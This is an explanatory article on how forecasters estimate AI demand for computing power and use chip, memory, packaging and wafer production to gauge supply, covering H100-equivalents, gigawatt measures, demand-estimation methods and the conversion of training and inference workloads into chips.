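# Estimating AI demand for computing power, and the use of chip production as a measure of supply

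## What do forecasters mean by compute, and how is it counted?

In artificial intelligence, *compute* means the computation used to train or run a model, or the hardware capacity to perform it. Training uses data to set a model's internal numbers, and inference is the running of the finished model. Both consist of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and developers do nearly all of them on specialised chips that a handful of companies design and even fewer can manufacture. Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to estimate how much computation developers will want and how much hardware will exist to perform it. To estimate supply, most forecasters count chips, using the chip industry's output as a proxy for all the compute there will be.

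Forecasters care about the quantity of compute because AI models have improved as developers used more computation on them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips and longer training runs account for part of that growth, but the largest part comes from using more chips, about 40% according to an Epoch analysis that Grunewald and Phenicie cite in *How AI Chips Are Made*. The supply of chips also limits how many copies of a finished model can run at once. Dean (2025) needs that number for *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, because the scenario has AI systems doing much of the research on their successors.

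Computation is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one multiplication or addition of decimal numbers. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, reaches at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed, a single H100 running nonstop would have needed about 16,000 years to do the training. A chip's speed depends on how many bits (binary digits) it uses for each number. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

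### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many of these operations in parallel. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's B200, a GPU from the Blackwell generation, is a useful example.

Nvidia designs the B200 but does not manufacture it. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that designing a leading chip takes a year or longer. Nvidia sends the finished design, a set of files describing the circuit's physical layout, to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. Google goes through its partner Broadcom, which handles the physical design of the TPU and places the orders with TSMC, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

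TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Its machines deposit a layer of material, shine light through a stencil-like mask to print a pattern, etch away part of the layer, and repeat the process, through hundreds of steps. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A wafer that carries processor circuits is called a logic wafer. The B200's logic wafers are made with a process from TSMC's 5 nm generation, and Nvidia's next designs move to the 3 nm generation. Each finished wafer is cut into many rectangular dies, some of them defective, and the share of dies that work is the *yield*.

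A bare die is not yet much use for AI, because the numbers that make up a large model must be stored near the die and reach it quickly. They are held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory chips stacked with vertical connections through them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it and ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic dies in a single unit. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a data set on these inputs, assumes that making a chip uses up the logic wafer twelve weeks before the chip is sold, and the packaging and memory eight weeks before.

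Each B200 package holds two logic dies, which has caused some confusion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. You et al. worked out that he was counting dies, so the figure meant 3 million chips in the usual sense.

The finished package goes onto a circuit board, which goes into a server, and the server goes into a rack. Most Blackwell chips end up in a rack design that holds 72 of them, with one conventional processor for every two GPUs. Server makers sell some of these racks, and the big cloud companies assemble others for themselves. The rack then needs a building with power, cooling and network connections. One such building is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* profile estimates that it runs on B200s and the newer B300s. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns the chips, and the AI developers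 Anthropic and Cursor also use them. Companies often use chips that others own. For example, Microsoft rents chips to OpenAI, and Amazon rents them to Anthropic. A company's purchases can therefore be a poor measure of the compute available to it.

### The H100-equivalent

A plain headcount of chips says little, because they differ so much. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's peak speed and Google's TPUv7 about 2.3 times. Forecasters therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents, or H100e:

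H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the most detailed public count, converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) using peak 8-bit operations per second, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Dean uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is about 15,800 either way. Speed usually doubles when the length of the numbers halves, so the two methods mostly agree. They differ for a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, which would count for half as much in Epoch's method as in Dean's.

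Dean counts only "AI-relevant" chips, which must have a TPP of at least 4,000 and at least 4 TPP per square millimetre of die. This threshold is just below Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of 2021, and excludes laptop processors and old graphics cards. Epoch AI likewise excludes ordinary computing at a data centre from its site estimates.

An H100e figure can describe a stock, meaning the chips installed at some date, or a flow, meaning the chips produced over some period. For 2027, Dean projects a flow of 60 million H100e and a year-end stock of 100 million, so more than half of the world's AI hardware would be less than a year old. This is normal when production grows fast. If production multiplies by *g* each year, the last two years' output makes up 1 − 1/*g*² of everything ever produced. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview, the computing power of chips sold per quarter has grown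 by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the last two years' share is 84%. Epoch therefore sees little harm in ignoring retired chips when it adds up the stock. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100e around the start of 2026.

The growth rates of the stock of compute and of newly installed compute are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that in 2025 the stock tripled, while newly installed compute grew 2.7 times over the year before. Sales also differ from installations, because Epoch's sales data cover chips that are ready for use, some of which may not be switched on for a while.

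### What peak speed misses

These conversions use speeds from data sheets. Epoch AI calls H100e "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper", and the main problem is that it leaves out memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives the example of Nvidia's H200, which has the same logic die as the H100 but six stacks of newer memory, compared with the H100's five. Both chips count as one H100e, but the H200 is better at inference, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's numbers from memory and its arithmetic units are idle until they arrive. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* makes the same point about Chinese chips, where counting operations is "only half the story".

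H100e can overstate or understate the performance of new chips, because arithmetic speed doesn't always improve at the same rate as memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory speed only every 4.1, which would lead H100e to overstate new chips. More recent figures suggest an understatement. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which takes in memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long, many-step tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit compute, presumably because the newest systems improved more in memory and connections than in arithmetic. For some kinds of work, the error in H100e can therefore approach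 a factor of two over a single year.

How chips are arranged also affects how much compute they deliver. A real workload uses only a fraction of a chip's peak speed, called its *utilisation*. Dean assumes 40% for his FLOP figures. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia platform that uses one group of GPUs for the memory-heavy phase of inference and another for the arithmetic-heavy phase. This raises utilisation significantly without changing any of the figures on the data sheet.

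TPP is still useful despite these limits. Dean considers it most directly relevant to training and a strong proxy for inference, which seems right for a world total. But to estimate how many AI research agents a company could run, he instead uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor.

### Gigawatts

Forecasters also measure compute by the electrical power it uses. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), and San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Companies often announce the size of data centres in gigawatts, and outsiders can estimate power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Many H100e figures are themselves converted from power figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that its estimates for the leading developers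 start, where possible, from the power capacity those developers disclose.

"A gigawatt of compute" can refer to chip power, IT power or facility power. *Chip power* is the chips' rated maximum, about 1,000 watts each, and adds up to roughly half of what the whole facility draws. *IT power* covers all the computing equipment, and *facility power* adds another 20–50% for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Data centers* overview puts the 99 AI sites it covers at 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. Two forecasts in gigawatts may differ by a third only because they use different definitions.

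A gigawatt also supports more computation every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because chips became more efficient. OpenAI's growth fits that rate well. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. A forecast in gigawatts that leaves out the efficiency gain will understate growth in computing power, by more each year.

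Efficiency also differs between countries, so the choice of unit can change a conclusion. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware annex to a scenario about Europe's place in AI, measures compute in gigawatts, which puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11.5%. A footnote gives China's share in H100e as about 5%. The two shares imply that a gigawatt in China provides only about 40% as many H100-equivalents as a gigawatt elsewhere.

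Individual sites show the same gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profile, on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, or 476 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has 1,112,000 on 946 MW, or 1,175 per megawatt, and the ratio is again about 40%. (The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since Europe 2031 took its Chinese share in gigawatts from Epoch's data too.)

Europe 2031 kept gigawatts as its unit because governments plan their grids in gigawatts, and because its main comparison is between Europe and the United States, which use the same hardware. Those are fair reasons for the European numbers, but they don't justify using gigawatts for China, whose hardware is less efficient. In the forecast, China's share reaches around 15% in gigawatts by 2031, which would be about 7% in H100e if the efficiency gap stayed as it is.

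### Two meanings of "chip production"

When forecasters say that chip production limits compute, they can mean just the fabrication of logic wafers, which for AI chips is mostly done on TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes. Or they can mean the production of everything that goes into a finished AI chip, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging.

Counts of chips produced in the narrow and broad senses can differ on the same day. Epoch AI notes in its component data that, at the end of September 2025, some Blackwell chips had left wafer fabrication but had not yet been packaged or received their memory. Nvidia's supplier had produced them in the narrow sense but not in the broad one, because nobody could install them yet. The difference matters for forecasts because wafer capacity can be plentiful while finished chips are scarce. In April 2025, Dean expected this to be the case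 through 2027.

Counts of chip production can differ widely depending on which chips they include. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, whereas the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000. They suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. That would exclude chips assembled in China from foreign parts, and Huawei had relied on logic dies from TSMC and imported HBM until the US tightened its export controls.

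Even the broad sense of compute covers only the chip package. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent roughly $53 billion on components in 2025, a figure that excludes the networking, cooling, power equipment and buildings around the chips.

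## How is future demand for AI computing estimated?

Forecasters use current data to estimate how much computation AI developers and their customers will want in future years. They have five main methods: extending the trend in computation used for training runs, adding up current use, working back from revenue, following company budgets, and reading what chip suppliers tell investors. The estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because the methods measure different things and partly because "demand" is ambiguous unless a price is specified.

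### Extending the trend in training runs

The simplest method starts from a recent large training run and assumes constant growth:

future training run = recent training run × (growth factor per year)^(number of years)

In a 2024 study of whether AI scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI assumed that training compute would grow fourfold each year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of that year, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so six years of fourfold growth would bring the figure to roughly 2 × 10²⁹. That would exceed the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Few technologies have grown so fast. At their peak rates, mobile phone adoption doubled each year and genome sequencing grew 3.3 times.

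The projection has held up well so far. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 25 times as much, which is almost exactly fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, and six years at that rate would make the 2030 run nearly four times as large as projected.

Even a correct trend gives only the size of the largest training run, leaving out inference, smaller runs and experiments, which may together use most of the hardware. Dean estimates that the leading AI company of 2027 will use 35% of its compute for research experiments and 20% to generate synthetic training data. FLOP also don't translate directly into hardware. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and training runs to last three times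 as long. A run 5,000 times larger than Llama 3.1's would then need only about 200 times the power, or 6 GW.

The main weakness of this method is that it doesn't explain why the trend would continue. Epoch AI asked whether electricity, chips and data would allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and concluded that they probably would. It mostly did not address whether any developer would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

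### Adding up use

A forecaster can also build demand up from the people who use AI. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition with every parameter (internal number) that it uses, so the cost is about two FLOP per active parameter. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. The formula for inference is:

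FLOP per day = users × tokens per user per day × 2 × active parameters

The investment writer itsericding, in *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, estimated that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion monthly users in 2025. If each used 10,000 tokens a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters (both round figures assumed for illustration), the total would be 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so 70,000 would be enough. Yet Dean estimates that OpenAI was already renting about 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024.

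Training and research account for part of that gap. Inference also tends to run well below 40% utilisation, and a company needs spare chips for the busiest hours. But the example mostly shows how much the estimate depends on its assumptions. A user who gives an AI agent a task lasting several hours may use hundreds of times as many tokens as one who asks a few questions, so demand could rise even if the number of users stayed the same.

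itsericding applied this approach to the whole world, adding image and video generation, self-driving vehicles and training. The result for 2025 was 12.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, rising to 65.7 × 10²⁷ in 2027. At 40% utilisation, fewer than a million H100s could have done all of the 2025 work, against the 15 million H100e or more in Epoch AI's count of the world's stock. Many of those chips arrived late in the year, and real utilisation may be a good deal lower, but neither is likely to explain a gap of this size. Unless most of the world's AI chips stood idle, the estimate missed most of what they were doing.

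The forecast was also unstable. A single revision raised expected image and video demand about sixfold and cut expected demand for language models by 18% because user growth was slowing. The cut was reasonable if tokens per user were going to stay roughly constant. Adding up use can show which assumption matters most, but the totals will be unreliable while developers largely do not disclose their token counts and model sizes.

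### Working back from revenue

Revenue is easier to observe than tokens, at least for companies whose figures reach the press. If a forecaster knows what share of revenue an AI company spends on serving its customers, the calculation is short:

added gigawatts = added annual revenue × share spent on inference ÷ yearly cost of a gigawatt

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated Anthropic's demand for compute from its revenue growth in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026. Anthropic had recently been adding up to $6 billion of revenue a month (the calculation works if this is annualised revenue), and Patel assumed it would keep adding that much for ten months, or $60 billion in total. Based on Anthropic's reported gross margin, about $40 billion of this would go on compute. Renting a gigawatt cost about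 $10 billion a year, so Anthropic would need another 4 GW for inference alone. It had between 2 and 2.5 GW at the time.

The estimate is quite sensitive to its inputs. Patel's interviewer put the cost of a gigawatt at $10–13 billion, and at $13 billion the estimate falls from 4 GW to about 3 GW. It would also fall to 3 GW if inference took half of the added revenue instead of two thirds, and to 2.3 GW with both changes. Patel left out growth in training by assuming that the research fleet would stay the same size, which is almost certainly too low for a company competing to build better models.

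The estimate is also circular. Anthropic can only earn revenue from customers it has the chips to serve, so a revenue forecast already assumes that the company will get the compute. If it doesn't, it won't earn the revenue, and the estimate will have measured demand that nobody could meet. The company may also choose to buy less compute than its growth implies. Patel said that Anthropic had deliberately signed fewer contracts than it could have, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than expected. OpenAI had a similar need and signed far more.

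### Following the budgets

The large cloud companies publish their capital spending, and a forecaster can turn it into chips:

H100e bought = capital spending × share spent on AI servers ÷ cost per H100e

Ajeya Cotra used an early form of this method in her 2020 draft report on AI timelines. She projected how much a developer might be willing to spend on a single training run and how much computation a dollar would buy, then multiplied the two. Dean applied the idea to whole companies. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025, and Dean assumed that 70% would go on AI servers at about $23,000 per H100e, which gives 2.4 million H100e.

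The share of the budget spent on servers is the least certain input. In 2024 it ranged from 33% at Amazon to 55% at Microsoft, and Dean expected it to rise at every company he looked at. For Amazon, the assumed rise from 33% to 48% added more to his estimate than budget growth did. Cost per H100e also differs between buyers. In 2024, Google, which has its own TPUs, paid about $22,000, while Microsoft paid $39,000.

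Budgets have since grown much larger. The bank UBS expects AI-related capital spending worldwide to reach about $900 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Financial Express' *UBS stays bullish on Broadcom’s AI story* (2026). At Dean's 2025 price of about $22,000 per H100e, the 2026 spending would buy 20 million H100e if half went on servers and 29 million if 70% did. Both numbers would be higher at 2026 prices, since computing power keeps getting cheaper.

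A bigger problem is that companies can spend money years before the capacity it pays for is installed. In March 2026, forecasts of that year's capital spending by Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft added up to about $600 billion. Patel's interviewer pointed out that at current rents this would pay for close to 50 GW, far more than anyone was going to install. Patel expected about 20 GW of new capacity in the United States that year, some of it built by other companies. He explained that much of the money was for later years. Google's $180 billion included deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029, and construction work on data centres for 2027. Similarly, some of the hardware arriving in 2026 had been paid for in 2025. The 50 GW figure would have been too high in any case, because it divides the cost of building capacity by a single year's rent. Capital spending is therefore better evidence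 of what companies expect to want over several years than of how many chips they will take in one.

### Reading suppliers' order books

Chip suppliers see orders long before anyone switches on the hardware, and they tell their investors what revenue to expect. Dividing that revenue by the revenue per chip, or per gigawatt, gives an estimate of future shipments:

expected shipments = forecast revenue ÷ revenue per unit

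In September 2026, Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, forecast AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* (2026). The company expects Anthropic to deploy 10 GW of its chips in 2028, and sees a path for OpenAI to deploy more than 5 GW. If those two were its only customers, the 2028 forecast would imply revenue of about $15 billion per gigawatt. The true figure must be lower because Broadcom has other customers.

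Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres, 110% more than a year earlier. It expects about $130 billion in the following quarter, and it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which runs to January 2028, from about 70% to 75%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Some of that growth may come from higher prices, since Nvidia plans new pricing to cover its rising costs. If so, dividing the forecast revenue by the old price would overestimate the number of chips.

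TSMC manufactures for both companies, so its forecasts should cover most of the market. In January 2026 it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a percentage in the mid-to-high 50s each year from 2024 to 2029, or roughly nine- or tenfold over the five years, according to MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July the company said AI growth was stronger than it had expected but declined to give a new number, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). It raised its forecast of total sales growth for 2026 from about 30% in January to just over 40% in July, and then to 44% in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Total sales are a less precise measure of AI demand, because smartphones still provide about a fifth of TSMC's revenue.

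These forecasts have a great advantage over the other methods because the companies can lose a lot of money if they are wrong. But they are forecasts of sales, which depend on supply during a shortage. Tan said that demand for 2027 exceeded his figure and that Broadcom had based the figure on the supply it had secured. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) adds that the forecast also reflected the availability of data-centre sites. Nvidia raised its forecast partly because it expected to obtain more manufacturing capacity. Comparing these forecasts with supply therefore can't show whether demand is larger, because the forecasts themselves depend on supply.

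Forecasters can also easily count the same demand several times. For example, the same gigawatt of chips for Anthropic can appear in Anthropic's plans, a cloud company's capital budget, Broadcom's forecast and TSMC's forecast.

### Demand at what price?

In economics, demand is the quantity that buyers would take at a given price. None of the five formulas accounts for how that quantity changes with price. Three of them use a price or a cost, but only to convert dollars into hardware. Omitting the effect of price does little harm while prices are stable and anyone can buy what they want at the going rate. In 2026, however, AI chip prices have not been stable, and not everyone has been able to buy the chips they want at the going rate.

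When supply is short, recorded use reflects only what suppliers could deliver, so it understates what buyers wanted. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between demand and supply was still large and that customers kept raising their requests (Zheng, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). He could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

A supplier has reasons to talk like this in front of investors, so the rental price of older chips is better evidence. Patel puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over a five-year life, and a typical rent in 2024 at about $2 an hour. That rent would normally have fallen to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027 as Nvidia's faster Blackwell and Rubin chips reached the market. Instead, he had seen AI developers sign two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40, which indicates that they couldn't get enough new chips.

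Most prices can't adjust so freely. Over 98% of the compute at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, is on contracts longer than three years. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour orders it accepted at older prices. It also reports Nvidia's statement that demand exceeds supply. The two are connected, because customers want more chips at the older prices than they would at higher ones. If Nvidia charges more in fiscal 2028, part of the excess demand may disappear even if interest in AI hasn't fallen.

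Queues also encourage *double ordering*. A buyer who expects to receive half of an order has a reason to ask for twice as much, or to place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later. Orders then overstate demand, especially when the shortage is worst, which is also when forecasters have the least other evidence. The rising requests Wei described could reflect real growth, double ordering, or both. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the orders would remain if the shortage ended.

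Cheaper computation can raise total spending on it. If the price halves and use more than doubles, spending rises, and economists say that the price elasticity of demand is greater than one. Better algorithms have much the same effect because they cut the computation that each task needs. Patel's comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that demand has been elastic so far. GPT-5.4 is cheaper to run than GPT-4 was, so an H100 can produce more tokens with it, and the tokens are better. He guesses that the most customers would ever have spent on GPT-4 was between a few billion dollars and some tens of billions, and that the figure for GPT-5.4 is probably above $100 billion. These are rough guesses, and the newer model is so much more capable that quality may explain more of the difference than price does. Still, a forecaster who subtracts every efficiency gain from future demand assumes an elasticity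 of zero, which looks clearly wrong.

### The warning from electricity

Forecasters have overestimated computers' electricity use before. In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that even senior officials believed this, and that investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. In 2025, data centres used 4–5% of US electricity.

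Lovins sees the same thing happening with AI. The International Energy Agency cites outside estimates of data centres' electricity use in 2030, and the highest is about seven times the lowest. In Texas, requests to connect large new users to the grid rose from 41 GW to 99 GW in about a year, when the record peak demand for the whole state grid was 85.5 GW. Lovins expects that many of the proposed data centres will never be built. He also describes large technology companies playing suppliers and communities off against each other to win tax breaks. A company that does this could easily appear in more than one queue, which is double ordering of grid connections instead of chips.

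Lovins also argues that the energy needed for a given AI task may fall by about 75% a year, so use would have to quadruple every year just to keep electricity demand level. He acknowledges that cheaper AI encourages people to use more of it, but he considers the size of this effect unknowable and thinks it reckless to build power plants on the assumption that it will be large.

Demand has favoured suppliers since he wrote that in May 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue has more than doubled in a year, and old chips rent for more than they did. This is strong evidence against a collapse of demand in 2026, but much weaker evidence about demand over the lifetime of a power plant, which needs 20 to 30 years of paying customers, or even of a chip factory. TSMC has responded to customer demand by adding another 3 nm factory in Tainan to its plans, with volume production due in the first half of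 2028, according to Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*. The factory will need customers then and for years afterwards. Zavier Wong, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), warns that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, either because of funding costs or because AI developers slowed their work on new models.

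Suppliers respond to this kind of worry by pointing to their contracts; the coal industry's 1999 forecast had no comparable backing. Broadcom has agreements for more than 20 GW of computing capacity through 2028. Nvidia has committed $390 billion to its own suppliers, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and $203 billion of the current total falls in fiscal 2028. OpenAI rents most of its compute on five-year terms.

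The reliability of this answer depends on who has promised to pay whom. Nvidia's $390 billion is what it owes for memory, wafers and packaging. It shows that Nvidia is confident, but it doesn't oblige customers to buy chips. The customers' own contracts are only as reliable as their ability to pay. Patel recalls that for about four months in late 2025 and early 2026, sellers refused to sign with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay, but changed their minds once it had raised $110 billion.

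Lovins proposes that regulators make data-centre developers guarantee their power payments with bonds or insurance, so that someone with money at stake has to price the risk of default. The same test would suit chips. Loosely similar guarantees now exist. Nvidia is providing $105 billion of credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases, and Tan says that Broadcom is helping to create sources of financing for Anthropic and OpenAI. These arrangements protect the landlords and lenders, which is part of what Lovins wanted. But the guarantor profits from selling the chips, so its guarantee isn't an independent judgement that the demand is real.

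## How is a quantity of computation converted into chips and wafers?

To convert a quantity of computation into wafers, a forecaster divides it by the amount one chip can perform, then divides the resulting number of chips by the number each wafer yields. Several of the inputs are assumptions, and a reasonable change to just one can double the estimate.

### Chips for a training run

For training, the formula is:

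chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds of training)

The computation needed to train a model depends on the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, three times as much as running the model, because the chips must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

The formula can be tested on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic over 72 days. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, the formula gives 16,000 H100s, which is the number Meta used.

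Epoch AI applied the same formula to the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that it projected for 2030. It assumed 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 reaches 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, along with 40% utilisation and six months of training (1.58 × 10⁷ seconds). Each H100 would do 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in that time, so the run would need about 16 million H100e. Epoch AI rounded this up to almost 20 million. If one AI developer can get 20% of the world's output, about 100 million H100e must exist, or 80 million without the rounding.

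Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | H100e for the run | H100e in the world, at a 20% share |
|---|---|---|
| None (six months, 8-bit, 40% utilisation) | 16 million | 79 million |
| Three months of training | 32 million | 159 million |
| Nine months of training | 11 million | 53 million |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 32 million | 159 million |
| 30% utilisation | 21 million | 106 million |
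| 50% utilisation | 13 million | 63 million |

The effects of these changes multiply, so a three-month run in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation would need 85 million H100e. The size of the run matters just as much. If training runs grew fivefold a year, the 2030 run would need 50 to 60 million H100e on the original assumptions.

Developers can choose how long to train. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for a three-month run would cost about $200 billion, and that doubling the duration would roughly halve that cost. But a longer run delays the model and makes it harder to adopt better methods that appear in the meantime. Epoch AI expected runs to last between two and nine months.

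The 20% share is the weakest of these assumptions. In an appendix to the same study, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run could use 26% of the world's stock of AI chips, with a range of 16–40%. The central figure is based on Google, which Epoch AI thought held about a third of the stock and could devote 80% of its chips to training. A 26% share would lower the world total to about 60 million H100e. Dean expects much less of the stock to go to training. In his forecast, the leading company has at most 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 and spends about 20% of that on training runs, because research experiments and synthetic data take up much of the rest. A single run would then get no more than 4% of the stock, and the world would need at least 400 million H100e. The two estimates use the same formula and chip but differ by a factor of more than six.

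The 100 million is best read as a stock, since the developer needs all its chips running at the same time but can collect them over several years. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, the last year's production makes up 60% of the stock, so factories would have to produce about 60 million H100e in that year. (Epoch AI's study also contains another 100 million, which is easy to confuse with this one. It is the number of H100e that the study thinks chipmakers could supply for a single run by 2030, and it would support a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.)

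The number of physical chips would be far smaller. Epoch AI assumed that the performance of leading chips would keep improving by about 40% a year, or roughly eightfold by 2030. At that rate, 2 million chips of the 2030 generation could do the work of 16 million H100s. According to projections that Epoch AI used, Nvidia expected to ship about 2 million H100s in 2024.

### Chips for running a model

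Inference is harder to convert, because either arithmetic or memory can hold a chip back. If arithmetic is the limit, each chip produces:

tokens per second = peak FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to reread the parameters from memory for each token. The chip can spread the cost of each reading by working on many users' requests together, in a *batch*. Each pass through the parameters then gives every user in the batch one more token. If memory is the limit, each chip produces:

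tokens per second = batch size × memory bandwidth ÷ (parameters × bytes per parameter)

The lower of the two results applies. Dividing the tokens that customers want each second by this number gives the number of chips.

Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters and stores each in one byte. It takes up 50 GB, which fits in the 80 GB of an H100. The chip reads about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it can read the whole model 60 times a second and produce 60 tokens per second for a single user. Its arithmetic units could produce 20,000 at peak speed, so more than 99% of their capacity is unused. With 32 users at once, the chip produces about 1,900 tokens per second, and with about 330 it reaches the full 20,000. Adding more users after that only slows down everyone's answers. A service producing a million tokens per second would need about 520 H100s if each chip served 32 users at once, but only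 50 if each served 330.

Epoch AI derives the batch size at which arithmetic takes over from memory as the limit:

batch size = peak FLOP/s × bytes per parameter ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The size of the model cancels out. The number format usually makes no difference either, because switching from 8 bits to 4 halves the bytes and, on chips built for it, doubles the speed.

Training a model and reading a user's prompt both involve many tokens at once, so arithmetic is usually the limit. Memory is usually the limit when the model writes its answer, especially if a company keeps batches small to give users fast responses.

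The arithmetic limit is harder to reach in real services than the example suggests. The chip also has to store a record of each conversation and reread it for every new token. In the example, 330 users would share the remaining 30 GB, or about 90 MB each, and a long conversation takes up more than that. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token also need larger batches, because different users' tokens use different parameters and the chip has to read nearly all of them. If one parameter in ten is active, the crossover rises from 330 users to 3,300.

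Developers also have to split large models across many chips, and data moves more slowly between chips than within them. Patel says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran its model on 160 GPUs at a time. He says data moves at tens of terabytes per second or more inside a chip, about one terabyte per second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. He estimates that Blackwell chips outperform the H100's generation by a factor of about 20 when models like DeepSeek's write 100 tokens per second, although their peak arithmetic speeds differ only by a factor of two or three. A forecaster who used H100e to convert that workload from one generation to the other would be wrong by a factor of seven to ten.

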